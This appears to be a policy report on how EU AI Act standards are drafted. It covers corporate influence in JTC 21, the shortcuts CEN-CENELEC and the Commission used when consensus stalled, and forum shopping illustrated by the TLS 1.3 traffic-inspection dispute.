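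Multinational companies can join the national committee of every country where they have an office. One anonymous expert told the observatory about people from seven countries who raised similar points in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. Their agreement might have reflected the position of one company, although agreement across seven delegations would normally be good evidence of consensus. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described a similar pattern with two experts from different countries.

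National rules reduce this influence but don't remove it. A head of delegation, for example, must keep to the position the national committee agreed on. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations. Those employees could still influence how firmly a delegation argued its position, or what the national committee decided beforehand.

JTC 21 has some protection that the Office Open XML ballot lacked. Nobody can add countries to the vote on standards the Commission has requested, and CEN's population test prevents a few small countries from approving a text on their own. But weighting votes by population also makes a few large national committees more valuable to anyone who wants to block a text.

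Companies' interests also differ. The observatory's corporate members include DEKRA, which inspects and certifies products and may gain from stricter testing. A large developer can also benefit from costly requirements if smaller competitors can't afford them. Capture could therefore make a standard too demanding or too weak. But Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told the observatory that many participants preferred best practice to enforceable requirements.

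### Who drafts the AI standards

A national AI committee may have more than a hundred members on paper, but one official told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 follow the work and at most five write the text. This helps large companies, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, because a working group often starts with an empty page and asks for contributions. A company that already has an internal AI policy can offer it as the first draft, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company will have to change.

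Much of the drafting also happens before European experts start work. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. The observatory could identify the editors of seven of those international texts, and six of these editors worked for companies. A Huawei executive chaired SC 42. An expert who worked in both committees said that technology companies had often lobbied successfully to keep ISO/IEC standards as recommendations, because requirements cost industry money.

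That is the most direct testimony so far that industry opposition weakened AI standards. It comes from one anonymous person who named no clause, so it can't show how often this happened or whether a majority wanted the stronger wording.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is a better-documented test of what control of a draft can achieve. A Microsoft employee edited the standard in SC 42 and then edited the corresponding project in JTC 21. The same anonymous expert described a big push by American technology companies to use 42001 for the AI Act's quality management requirement. Other experts resisted, and the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. JTC 21 then wrote EN 18286 instead.

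Holding the editor's job was therefore not enough when other members understood the problem and the Commission could refuse to cite the result. NIST, by contrast, could have rejected the Dual EC generator but relied on the NSA's judgement. The companies did gain a year's delay. Some people the observatory interviewed thought this was deliberate, but nobody has published evidence that it was.

Representatives of small businesses, unions and consumers also hold some influential positions. Small Business Standards convenes the working group that writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. A convenor judges when the group agrees, but can't dictate the text. If a few people take over the writing, as in the small drafting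 group of October 2025, who is chosen for that matters more than who sits on the full committee.

### Outlasting people who can't afford to attend

Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel costs. A company can treat these as business expenses and assign the same employee to a committee for ten years, but at a small charity, one standard may take most of one person's time. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that combining members' feedback with active participation in meetings was a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit waited nine months to get access to documents.

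Long disputes increase this advantage. If a meeting costs €1,500 to attend and a group holds six a year, a three-year delay adds €27,000 per person, before salaries. Civil society groups may therefore accept a weak clause on human oversight to save their remaining time for the clause on discrimination.

International work adds another set of meetings. Dornier pointed out that organisations with a recognised place in European standardisation don't automatically have one at ISO and IEC, and would need twice the resources to follow both. When experts in JTC 21 leave a question to SC 42, groups that can't attend SC 42 lose their chance to respond.

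The EU pays for some participation. On average, the Commission provides these amounts each year:

| Organisation | Interest represented | EU grants per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

EU grants to the four organisations total about €4.2 million, but this covers all their standardisation work, from toys to machinery. If each person cost €100,000, ETUC's grant would pay for fewer than four people across all sectors. The Commission's evaluation found that EU funding offset most of the four organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory considers the money insufficient. Both can be right, since a grant can cover the work an organisation does without letting it send as many people as companies do.

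Funding does not give the four European organisations a vote, and they told the Commission's evaluators that fragmented participation at national level reduces their influence. Grants to civil society groups that join national committees might therefore increase civil society's influence more than further grants to the four organisations. The Commission has funded some experts from such groups through other programmes, including StandICT.eu.

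### The case for industry seats

The Commission defends companies' central role by arguing that they have the technical knowledge to turn legal duties into specifications and will be the main users of the standards. Early standardisers admitted manufacturers for much the same reasons. A committee without AI developers might require a test that doesn't work on current models, or ask for records that no system can produce.

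Companies' expertise is a good reason to let them speak, but a weaker reason to let them decide what risk is acceptable. An engineer at a hiring software company may know best how to measure wrongful rejections, but has no special knowledge of how many are acceptable. The two questions are hard to keep separate in a committee, because the person who knows which measurements are possible can also make a strict limit look impractical.

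Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a strong objection to excluding experts with conflicts of interest, but a public register could disclose those conflicts without excluding anyone. It could name each expert's employer and each consultant's clients on AI matters.

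The Commission objects to publishing meeting documents partly on commercial grounds. It argues that releasing preparatory texts would harm the interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations that sell standards. It also argues that the court ruling that gave the public access to harmonised standards doesn't cover drafts or minutes, because these have no legal effect.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

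Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In it, she asked how many members represented each interest and requested a list of names and affiliations for inspection. The Commission answered in February 2026 with the questionnaire result but no official figures.

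By April, Anjinho thought some matters had become clearer, including how the Commission monitored the work. In her letter calling for a meeting with Commission staff, she identified transparency as the main open issue. She noted that the EU's Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest might also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records the decision of 25 November, in which Anjinho found no maladministration. She noted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, would review the substance of the standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and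 made several suggestions.

The Ombudsman's decision is some evidence against the claim that the Commission had handed the AI Act to companies without supervision. It does not show that JTC 21's membership is balanced, because the inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, and CEN and CENELEC are outside her jurisdiction. Her suggestions are also not binding.

Legislators could go further and stop using standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights, as BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposed for the EU. Companies could still supply most of the experts, but on fewer questions where their interests conflict with the public's. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested an AI benchmarking institute to take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately. It would need its own protection against capture, particularly if it depended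 on AI companies for access to their models. The EU has an opportunity to change the rules because the Commission has proposed replacing the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, as *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reported in October.

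## Shortcuts when consensus comes too late

While a committee is deadlocked, the default outcome applies, which for AI testing is often no standard. Someone else can end the wait by choosing between the rival proposals, skipping one of the votes or writing the text. Each shortcut saves time by giving more power to one person or group, and its effect on safety depends largely on who that is.

### A neutral member who can break a tie

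Farrell and Simcoe model a war of attrition in which the sponsor with the weaker proposal gives way first, but often only after a long delay. They then add a third member who has no stake in either proposal, doesn't know which is better, and decides only how long to wait before tossing a coin.

Waiting has a benefit, because sponsors with weak proposals drop out and the coin toss is then between better ones. It also postpones whatever good the standard would do. Let q be the quality of the weakest proposal that would still be in contention, G(q) the average quality of all proposals at least that good, and v the vested interest, (W − L)/L. The neutral member should keep waiting as long as

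G(q) > (1 + v)q.

Suppose v = 1.5, as in the earlier example, and a proposal's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Once sponsors with proposals below q have conceded, the remaining proposals have an average quality of (10 + q)/2. The condition is then (10 + q)/2 > 2.5q, which holds until q reaches 2.5, when the neutral member should toss the coin.

| Method | Average quality of the chosen proposal, discounted for delay |
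|---|---|
| Coin toss on the first day | 5.0 |
| Waiting until a sponsor concedes | 4.9 |
| Coin toss once sponsors with proposals below 2.5 have conceded | 5.6 |

If the sponsors discount future benefits at 10 per cent a year, the neutral member steps in after just under a year. Without this member, the average wait would be 3.4 years. The weaker sponsor concedes before the coin toss in 44 per cent of disputes.

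A neutral member doesn't always improve matters. For some distributions of quality, Farrell and Simcoe find that an immediate coin toss is best, and for others that nobody should ever intervene. Their result also depends on these assumptions:

- There are two proposals, and the sponsors can't merge them or pay each other to concede.
- Both sponsors prefer either proposal to having no standard.
- A sponsor holds out longer only because its proposal is better.
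- The neutral member knows how large the stakes are and how much quality usually varies.
- Only the sponsors' benefits count, so the comparison leaves out users and the public.

The second assumption fails for a company that wants no testing requirement, because a coin toss between two tests would impose a standard the company would rather block. A tie-breaker could still help the public in this case, but the calculation above does not show by how much.

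Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a government agency with a deadline, neutral committee members with the deciding votes, or a very large customer could break a deadlock. They doubt that a standards body could openly toss a coin, because companies might then refuse to adopt the result. Such a rule would also be hard to introduce during a dispute, because a sponsor who knows its proposal is good prefers a longer wait.

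The tie-breaker in this model has very little power because it can only choose between texts others wrote. The shortcuts that governments and standards bodies have used for AI mostly let someone write or finish the text, who can then add or omit a safety measure.

### The October 2025 measures

At a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package for JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gives the aim as having the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The package changed the procedure in three ways:

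1. A small drafting group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments".
2. If national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote.
3. When they skipped the formal vote, JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, and would start preparing that version immediately after publication.

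Some experts in the working groups objected. ETUC reports that, in response, the chair of JTC 21 worked with the convenors and project leaders on an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account. The plan either did not satisfy everyone or came too late. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* reports that the leaders of several AI standards asked CEN and CENELEC to bring back consensus-building. Project leaders want their standards finished, so their protest is harder to dismiss as an attempt at delay.

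CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was temporary and that they had consulted the organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They also pointed out that each draft would still go to the working group and then to a public enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. The enquiry is a safeguard because national bodies can reject a draft there under the usual weighted thresholds. But a working group that gives "final comments" has less power than it had before, when it could hold a text back until its members reached consensus.

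#### Who gained from the measures

The drafting group gained the most. Choosing people who are already active saves time because they know the drafts, but it also favours organisations that can afford to send someone to every meeting. A trade union expert who attends a third of the meetings is less likely to qualify than a company employee who attends all of them. The group could still write strict standards if its members wanted to, and it would have fewer holdouts to satisfy than a full working group.

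Skipping the formal vote strengthens whoever wrote the enquiry draft. Suppose countries with 40 per cent of the population want a clause requiring outside tests of hiring software, but would accept the draft without it. If there are two votes, they can approve the enquiry draft, ask for the clause and hint that they may reject the final text. If there is only one, they must either accept the draft without the clause or reject it entirely. Countries that want to remove such a clause face the same choice, so skipping the vote makes strict measures harder both to add and to remove.

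The threat to vote no at the formal vote was never very strong, because CEN already discouraged members from reversing a yes vote unless the draft had changed substantially. CEN also warned members with technical comments to take care before voting yes at the enquiry, because the formal vote might be skipped. If more members respond by voting no at the enquiry, the shortcut could cause the delay it was meant to prevent.

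Civil society groups lose an opportunity to comment when CEN publishes a draft without a formal vote. According to CEN's guidance page *Formal Vote*, ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have the right to submit an opinion on a draft at that stage. Without the vote, they can still respond to the enquiry, but they can't comment on how the committee answered them.

Postponing comments matters more for a harmonised standard than for a purely voluntary one. Once the European Commission cites the first version, companies that follow it get the presumption of conformity, even if a comment has already identified a serious gap. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard with such a gap, so its assessment matters more when the formal vote is skipped. For the AI Act, Commission staff now do this assessment themselves instead of relying on outside consultants.

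#### From exception to default

CEN and CENELEC have since decided to make direct publication the normal route for all European standards. Their *Improving the EN Development Process* sets out the change, which takes effect in the first quarter of 2027. After a positive enquiry, the technical committee has six weeks to decide what to do next. If it doesn't reply, the central office goes ahead with publication.

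The new rules are stricter than the AI package in one respect. The committee must consider all the comments before direct publication, and any technical changes require a formal vote. But this gives a committee that wants to finish quickly a reason to reject technical changes, such as a better robustness test.

Other changes save time without taking power from anyone. Translators will work while national bodies prepare their positions, and working groups can start drafting while members vote on approving the project. The formal vote, where there still is one, will last four weeks.

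### How EN 18286 got through

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the only AI Act standard the Commission has cited so far. It seems to have passed without either of the main shortcuts. Its working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began their meeting, so the standard did not need the drafting group. The public enquiry ended on 22 January 2026.

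CEN and CENELEC probably held a formal vote as well. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue record, lists the stage "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" with the date 11 June. CEN circulates the result one business day after a vote closes, and the next step follows exactly one month later, which would be 12 July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives that same date for the standard's adoption. The dates would be unlikely to match if there had been no vote.

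The catalogue record gives no vote tally, so outsiders can't tell whether the vote was close. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) doesn't give one either, but it praises the standard's benefits for consumers and notes that ANEC's experts had pressed for clear requirements from the beginning.

It is also unclear what changed after the enquiry. The boards had allowed direct publication, so the most likely reason for a formal vote is that the committee had made technical changes. Almost five months passed between the end of the enquiry and the end of the vote. The catalogue describes the standard as primarily for providers of high-risk systems, a phrase missing from the scope of the enquiry draft. The phrase might have been added after the enquiry, or it might come from an older description of the project.

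*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, from Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October, a year and five days after the working group agreed. The working group is likely to take longer to agree on subjects that the Act settles in less detail.

The enquiry draft of EN 18286 also depends on work that JTC 21 had not finished. For more detail on fundamental rights, it refers readers to an annex of the risk management standard, which was still a working draft at the time. ETUC's account from November 2025 shows how far the other projects had to go:

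| Subject | Position in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Working group still examining objections to the clause on the risk management process |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | New scope approved, drafting in progress |
| Accuracy and robustness | New scope approved, drafting in progress |
| Data quality | Working draft expected in December |
| Bias | Working draft expected in December |
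| Cybersecurity | Sent to the Commission for a preview before public enquiry |
| System logging (led by ISO) | Three-month ballot due to open on 18 November |

According to CEN-CENELEC's 2025 annual report, however, the data quality standard, EN 18284, went to enquiry in November 2025. The number may be a mistake for EN 18286, which was out for enquiry at the time.

The cybersecurity draft went to public enquiry in May 2026, but several of the standards are now not due until April 2027, so the October 2025 measures will probably miss their target. They may still have saved time, but nobody knows how late the drafts would have been without them.

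### Three ways to replace or prepare a committee's text

When a committee is slow, governments can write the rules themselves, appoint someone to write them, or give the committee a draft to start from.

| Shortcut | Who writes the text | Who can stop it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common specifications | European Commission | National governments, in most cases | Presumption of conformity |
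| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent chairs | The Commission can refuse to approve it, and companies can refuse to sign | Signatories can use it to show compliance, without a presumption of conformity |
| NIST's zero drafts | NIST, a US government agency | Members of the standards body that receives the draft | None unless a standards body adopts it and a law or contract refers to it |

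#### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission write common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, deliver a standard that doesn't match the request, or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It can do this only if no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. A company that doesn't follow the specifications has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

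This lets the Commission set technical content, which it can't change in a harmonised standard. It could, for example, set a maximum rate of wrongful rejections for hiring software after a minority of countries had blocked one in CEN. National governments vote on the specifications, and approval requires 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population, the same percentages CEN uses. A few large countries could therefore block a specification as well as a standard, but government representatives would cast the votes on the specification.

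The prospect of common specifications also changes what a committee can agree on. In the earlier example with nine members and a six-vote rule, no other level could win enough votes to replace a default of 5. If the members expect the Commission to choose that level, they cannot agree on a different one, and the Commission's text applies. A moderate fallback can therefore prevent a committee from agreeing on its own standard.

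*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes how the Commission came to rely on this fallback. Ten product laws already allowed it, and the Commission proposed adding it to sixteen more in the Omnibus IV package. The brief criticises the proposal for not clearly requiring the Commission to consider harmonised standards first. It also says the proposal leaves unclear who would help draft the specifications and whether they would follow international standards, as WTO rules require. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, mentions its own critical assessment of common specifications from October 2024 in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*.

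These criticisms matter for safety because a closed drafting process can weaken a text as easily as strengthen it. A company that lacks the votes to block a clause in JTC 21 might persuade a few officials to leave it out, without any national committee's agreement. The Commission may also lack the staff to write detailed tests for every kind of high-risk system, which takes much more work than reviewing a committee's drafts.

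The Commission may need the fallback even when a committee agrees. According to Kommerskollegium, the standards bodies had not offered the Commission any harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts since March 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled on free public access to harmonised standards. ISO and IEC, which sell their standards, sued the Commission. If the dispute continues, it could delay JTC 21's logging standard, which ISO is leading, no matter how many countries support the text.

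#### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The EU used a different procedure to write its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote successive drafts and took comments from about a thousand participants, including AI developers, civil society groups and academics. The participants did not vote on the text, and the chairs did not need consensus. The code came out in July 2025, about two months after the AI Act's deadline and just over nine months after the first plenary meeting.

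An IETF chair who overrules an objection is supposed to explain why the group has answered it. The chairs of the Code could accept or reject comments on their own judgement, so they had more power over the text. Developers still had some influence because they could refuse to sign, as Meta did. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, so refusing gives it less influence than a veto would if there were no rule without agreement.

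The chairs included measures that no standards body appears to have adopted for frontier models. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer may release a model only if it judges the systemic risks (large-scale dangers, such as help with making biological weapons) to be acceptable, and outside evaluators must normally test the model too. This is some evidence that strong measures pass more easily when a minority cannot block them, although the chairs were also working from a law that already required developers to assess and reduce these risks.

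Much of the Code nevertheless resembles a management standard. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which requires developers to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. None of this limits how dangerous a model can be, and developers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

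No minority could have forced the chairs to replace a limit with a procedure. The chairs' choice therefore supports the view that committees also write procedures for reasons other than minority pressure, such as poor measurement. However, the chairs may have softened the text to persuade developers to sign.

The speed of the process may have left parts of the Code unclear. The Commission's analysis appeared more than a year after the Code and concentrates on the allocation of responsibilities because that measure most needed clarification. Standards committees also write vague clauses, but they can ask their members what a clause means before the vote.

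#### NIST's zero drafts

In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, began a pilot project to write "zero drafts" of AI standards. NIST collects suggestions from the public, prepares a text and offers it to a standards body, whose members can change or reject it. Early subjects included documenting datasets and models, and methods for testing AI systems.

A zero draft saves a working group the time it would spend writing a first draft from scratch. This may help more than shortening the ballot, because when the IEC sped up approval in the 1990s, drafting stayed about as slow as before. A zero draft also lets people who can't commit to years of meetings influence the text early by sending a single set of comments.

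NIST gains the advantage that companies with an internal AI policy have had in JTC 21, because members are likely to keep much of the first complete text they receive. For example, if the draft requires developers to report how much their test results vary, opponents have to argue for removing the clause, instead of supporters having to argue for adding it.

The committee's voting rule still applies, so a zero draft can't stop a determined minority from removing a strict measure. Zero drafts probably help most with technically difficult subjects that aren't very controversial, such as the format of a test report. Dual EC is a reason for caution, because committee members trusted a text from a government agency that knew more than they did. Public comments make a hidden weakness less likely if NIST also explains where each technical choice came from.

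### The proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would extend several of these shortcuts to all harmonised standards. At a hearing in March, its head of standards policy had already called the reform a core element of the EU's competitiveness strategy, according to the EESC's summary, *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026).

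EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the main measures:

- The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests.
- The regulation would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications as a fallback.
- Companies could use interim documents to help show that they comply while the full standard is still unfinished.
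- Other standards organisations could contribute to technical work that is urgent or highly specialised, and the EU could make more use of specifications written elsewhere.
- European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to involve small businesses, civil society, academics and public authorities.
- Standards developed under EU law would be free to read in dedicated repositories.

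The Commission estimates that the reform would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four and save €300 million a year (Bonini 2026, *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*). Four years is still more than twice the 23 months the Commission originally allowed for the AI Act standards. Four years from the May 2023 request would be May 2027, close to when several of those standards are now due.

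Deadlines and common specifications reinforce each other. A deadline alone puts little pressure on a committee, which can miss it and carry on working, but the pressure becomes serious if the Commission is ready to impose its own text as common specifications. The Commission would then resemble the agency in Farrell and Simcoe's model, except that it would write the text itself and have its own political aims. Members who expect to like the Commission's text would also have a reason to let the deadline pass.

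Interim documents could make deadlines harder to meet, because a company that can already use one has less need of the final standard and can hold out for longer. The effect on safety depends largely on which clauses go into the interim document. If it contains only the parts everyone accepts, companies could sell AI systems for years by meeting documentation requirements while the committee argues about tests.

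Outside organisations would gain influence over subjects that CEN and CENELEC handle slowly. This could help with AI security, where JTC 21 had no time to use the classifications of attacks on AI agents that specialists have published. It could also help an industry consortium get its own, weaker test into a European standard, depending on the conditions the EU sets for using outside work.

Reactions so far have been mostly favourable, with reservations about who takes part. Adach, writing for OpenForum Europe, expects significant benefits for open-source organisations, which have struggled to fit into the present system. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, warned in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal risks reducing these businesses' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. On 3 December, SBS's *Joint position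 paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation of small firms.

The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal and can change it, so the current rules will probably govern most of the remaining AI Act standards, unless those standards fall much further behind schedule.

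## Taking a rejected proposal to another body

A sponsor who loses in one committee can try another, as the supporters of Simon and Speck did. Economists call this forum shopping. It limits the power of a blocking minority, which can stop a text only in the committee where it sits.

### Lerner and Tirole's model

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, treat a standards body as a certifier whose approval helps people judge something they can't easily test. In their model, some bodies care mainly about users, while others give more weight to the profits of the proposal's sponsor. A tougher body is less likely to approve a proposal, but its approval makes users more willing to adopt it. The sponsor therefore picks the most favourable body whose approval will still persuade users.

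Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, write users' benefit from a proposal as a + b + c:

- a is the proposal's known strength.
- b is its hidden quality, which the body can discover but users can't.
- c is the value of any concessions the sponsor makes, such as a free patent licence.

The body approves the proposal when a + b + c + απ is at least zero, where π is the sponsor's profit from adoption and α is the weight the body gives to that profit. Users know how lenient the body is and adopt what it approves only if they expect to benefit on average.

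Suppose a company wants others to use its method for testing AI systems. Let a be −3, so nobody would adopt the method without some reassurance, and let b be equally likely to take any value between −10 and 10. Adoption is worth 10 to the company, which makes no concessions.

| Weight on the company's profit (α) | Lowest b approved | Chance of approval | Users' average benefit if approved | Do users adopt it? |
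|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 35% | 3.5 | Yes |
| 0.7 | −4 | 70% | 0 | Yes, but only just |
| 1 | −7 | 85% | −1.5 | No |

The company does best with the body in the middle row. Its chance of approval would be half as high at the strictest body, and users would ignore the most lenient one. If the method were more attractive to begin with, say a = −1, the company could choose a body with a weight of 0.9 and have a 90 per cent chance of approval.

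Concessions can make up for a body's lack of credibility. If the company makes a concession that costs it 1.5 and is worth 1.5 to users, they will accept the approval of the most lenient body in the table. The company's expected profit rises from 7 to 7.2.

Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on 59 standards bodies, mostly in information technology and telecommunications. They scored each from 0 to 4 for friendliness to sponsors. Bodies that required royalty-free patent licences averaged 0.6, and the others averaged 1.6. As the theory predicts, bodies that were friendlier to sponsors tended to require fewer concessions from them (a correlation of −0.53).

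The study scored consensus and supermajority rules as less friendly to sponsors than simple majorities, because practitioners had described them that way in interviews. Bodies with these stricter rules tended to require more concessions. But the concessions concerned patents and dispute settlement, so the study is only indirect evidence about safety requirements.

The prediction also depends on sponsors having many bodies to choose from. When there are few, a lenient body may have to demand large concessions for its endorsement to be credible, while a strict one may ask for less to attract strong proposals. Chiao and colleagues found that the predicted relationship was weaker in fields with fewer bodies. The EU recognises only three organisations as writers of European standards, and the Commission checks a harmonised standard before citing it, so a company seeking a presumption of conformity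 has less to gain from trying different bodies.

The model's main weakness for AI safety is its assumption that users bear the consequences of their own choices. When an employer chooses hiring software, applicants bear the consequences, so the need to persuade employers does little to protect applicants.

### What an alternative does to a veto

How an alternative body affects a veto depends on who can use that body. In the earlier example with nine members, a weak existing standard was a bigger obstacle to strict protection than having no standard. An industry consortium can create that obstacle from outside the committee by publishing a weak standard that companies adopt.

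A company that can leave for another body has more influence while it stays, because the other members want to keep it. A consumer group cannot credibly make the same threat, since AI developers are unlikely to follow it to a new organisation. An alternative body can therefore strengthen a developer's veto and weaken a consumer group's, even though the formal consensus rule treats both equally.

Members who want stricter rules can benefit too, if they include the companies that would have to implement the measure. Browser makers who could not get compulsory encryption into HTTP/2 imposed it themselves, so the minority's veto had little effect.

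*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) models sellers who apply first to a demanding certifier and move to an easier one if it rejects them. This strategy works better when buyers are unlikely to hear about the rejection. Standards bodies that debate in public make rejections easy to discover, but that won't deter a sponsor from trying another body if its customers already want the product.

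### Traffic inspection and TLS 1.3

Before version 1.3, TLS offered static RSA key exchange, in which a server had one long-lasting private key and anyone with a copy could decrypt recorded traffic. Banks and other large companies relied on this to monitor traffic inside their own networks, which they copied to devices that held the keys.

The same arrangement lets someone who steals the key read years of recorded connections. Forward secrecy prevents this by using a temporary key for each connection and then discarding it. According to Rapid7 (2016), the IETF's TLS group considered forward secrecy important enough to remove static RSA from the draft of TLS 1.3 in mid-2014.

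The banks objected more than two years later, on 22 September 2016, when Andrew Kennedy wrote to the group on behalf of BITS, a technology policy organisation representing about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. He asked the group to delay its last call until it had adopted a workable replacement. Banks decrypted traffic to detect fraud, malware and stolen data, and to trace faults through several layers of equipment. The law also required them to store the communications of some employees, including brokers, in readable form.

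Kennedy argued that the alternatives were worse. Monitoring software on every computer would be harder to maintain, and a monitored employee might disable it. Exporting each temporary key would not scale on busy servers, and intercepting connections would add delay at every monitoring point.

The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) flatly said no, because the group was trying to build a more secure internet. The group had removed static RSA about a dozen drafts earlier. In 2014 the banks could have tried to prevent consensus on removing it, but by 2016 they needed consensus to put something back.

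#### The IETF's refusal

The next proposal was to let a server reuse a key meant to be temporary and share it with monitoring devices. Ordinary browsers would need no changes, and their users might not notice. When the chairs asked for a hum on data-centre visibility in July 2017, the room was evenly split, according to Housley (2017). Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that Russ Housley, a former IETF chair, was advising the financial companies, so the companies had an advocate who knew the process.

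Housley thought the chairs should also have asked about a version that both sides of a connection had to accept. That October, Housley and Droms (2017) proposed one in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*. The browser and the server would each have to grant access explicitly.

In the email thread *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted* (2018), Stephen Farrell opposed giving the proposal any time at the March meeting because the group had already failed to agree on such work. Salowey, one of the chairs, answered that the group had not reached consensus to stop discussing it either.

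The IETF's minutes of the meeting record several security objections. Ted Lemon warned that governments might force operators to hand over keys. Another participant pointed out that a browser could agree to share its key without knowing who would receive it. Ben Schwartz doubted that the design suited catching data thieves, one of its purposes, because an intruder could use it to read everything crossing the network.

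Supporters said again that the feature was needed for fraud monitoring and troubleshooting. Kathleen Moriarty looked for a compromise that would confine it to servers inside a data centre, but supporters rejected this because some companies had clients outside the data centre, such as payment terminals in shops. The hum on adoption showed no consensus.

#### ETSI's version

ETSI published a different solution that autumn. Its cybersecurity committee had been working on inspection since 2017, when the IETF's security directors, Moriarty and Rescorla, expressed reservations about an earlier design. EFF, which opposed the banks' proposals, says BITS took the rejected idea to ETSI because ETSI was more willing to cooperate. ETSI (2018) described the result, "Enterprise TLS", as created by industry for industry.

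In ETSI's *Middlebox Security Protocol* (2019), the server reuses a long-lasting key, as in the proposal that split the IETF in 2017. The specification calls this design "1-sided" because one end of the connection enables inspection and the other can refuse only by disconnecting. The server must disclose the arrangement in its certificate, but an optional variant omits the notice if the client's operator already knows. The specification doesn't say what a browser should do with the notice.

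ETSI thus published a design with weaker consent than the one the IETF had refused in March 2018. A refusal can protect everyone who uses the original standard and still leave some people worse off than a compromise would have. Whether the IETF's refusal left people worse off depends on how widely companies use ETSI's version, which is unclear, and on whether those companies would have settled for the design the IETF refused.

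The IETF's security directors objected in December, first to the name, because ETSI had indicated in 2017 that it would not call its work TLS. They also wrote, in the IETF's letter to ETSI, that long-lasting keys violate the design assumptions of TLS 1.3. *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management* (Williams, 2018) quotes Tony Arcieri, who warned that a monitoring device holding the key could not only read traffic but also resume a session and impersonate the client.

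ETSI changed the name to Enterprise Transport Security but kept the design. It argued that companies unable to inspect TLS 1.3 might block it, which would force people back to older, less secure versions. EFF replied that companies can record what they need on servers they control, and leave out passwords.

Lerner and Tirole's model helps explain why the IETF's disapproval did not stop ETSI. The banks wanted the method for their own use, so ETSI did not have to persuade sceptical adopters. Ordinary TLS 1.3 software could connect without modification, so browser makers had no opportunity to reject the method as they had rejected unencrypted HTTP/2.

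A third organisation, NIST, later took up the same problem, working on a practical guide with banks, equipment makers, Housley, and Sean Turner, one of the TLS chairs. A draft of that guide, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Wells and colleagues, 2025), describes several working systems that inspect traffic while complying with the standard. NIST's *Now Available* announced the final version, which NIST (2025) dates to September.

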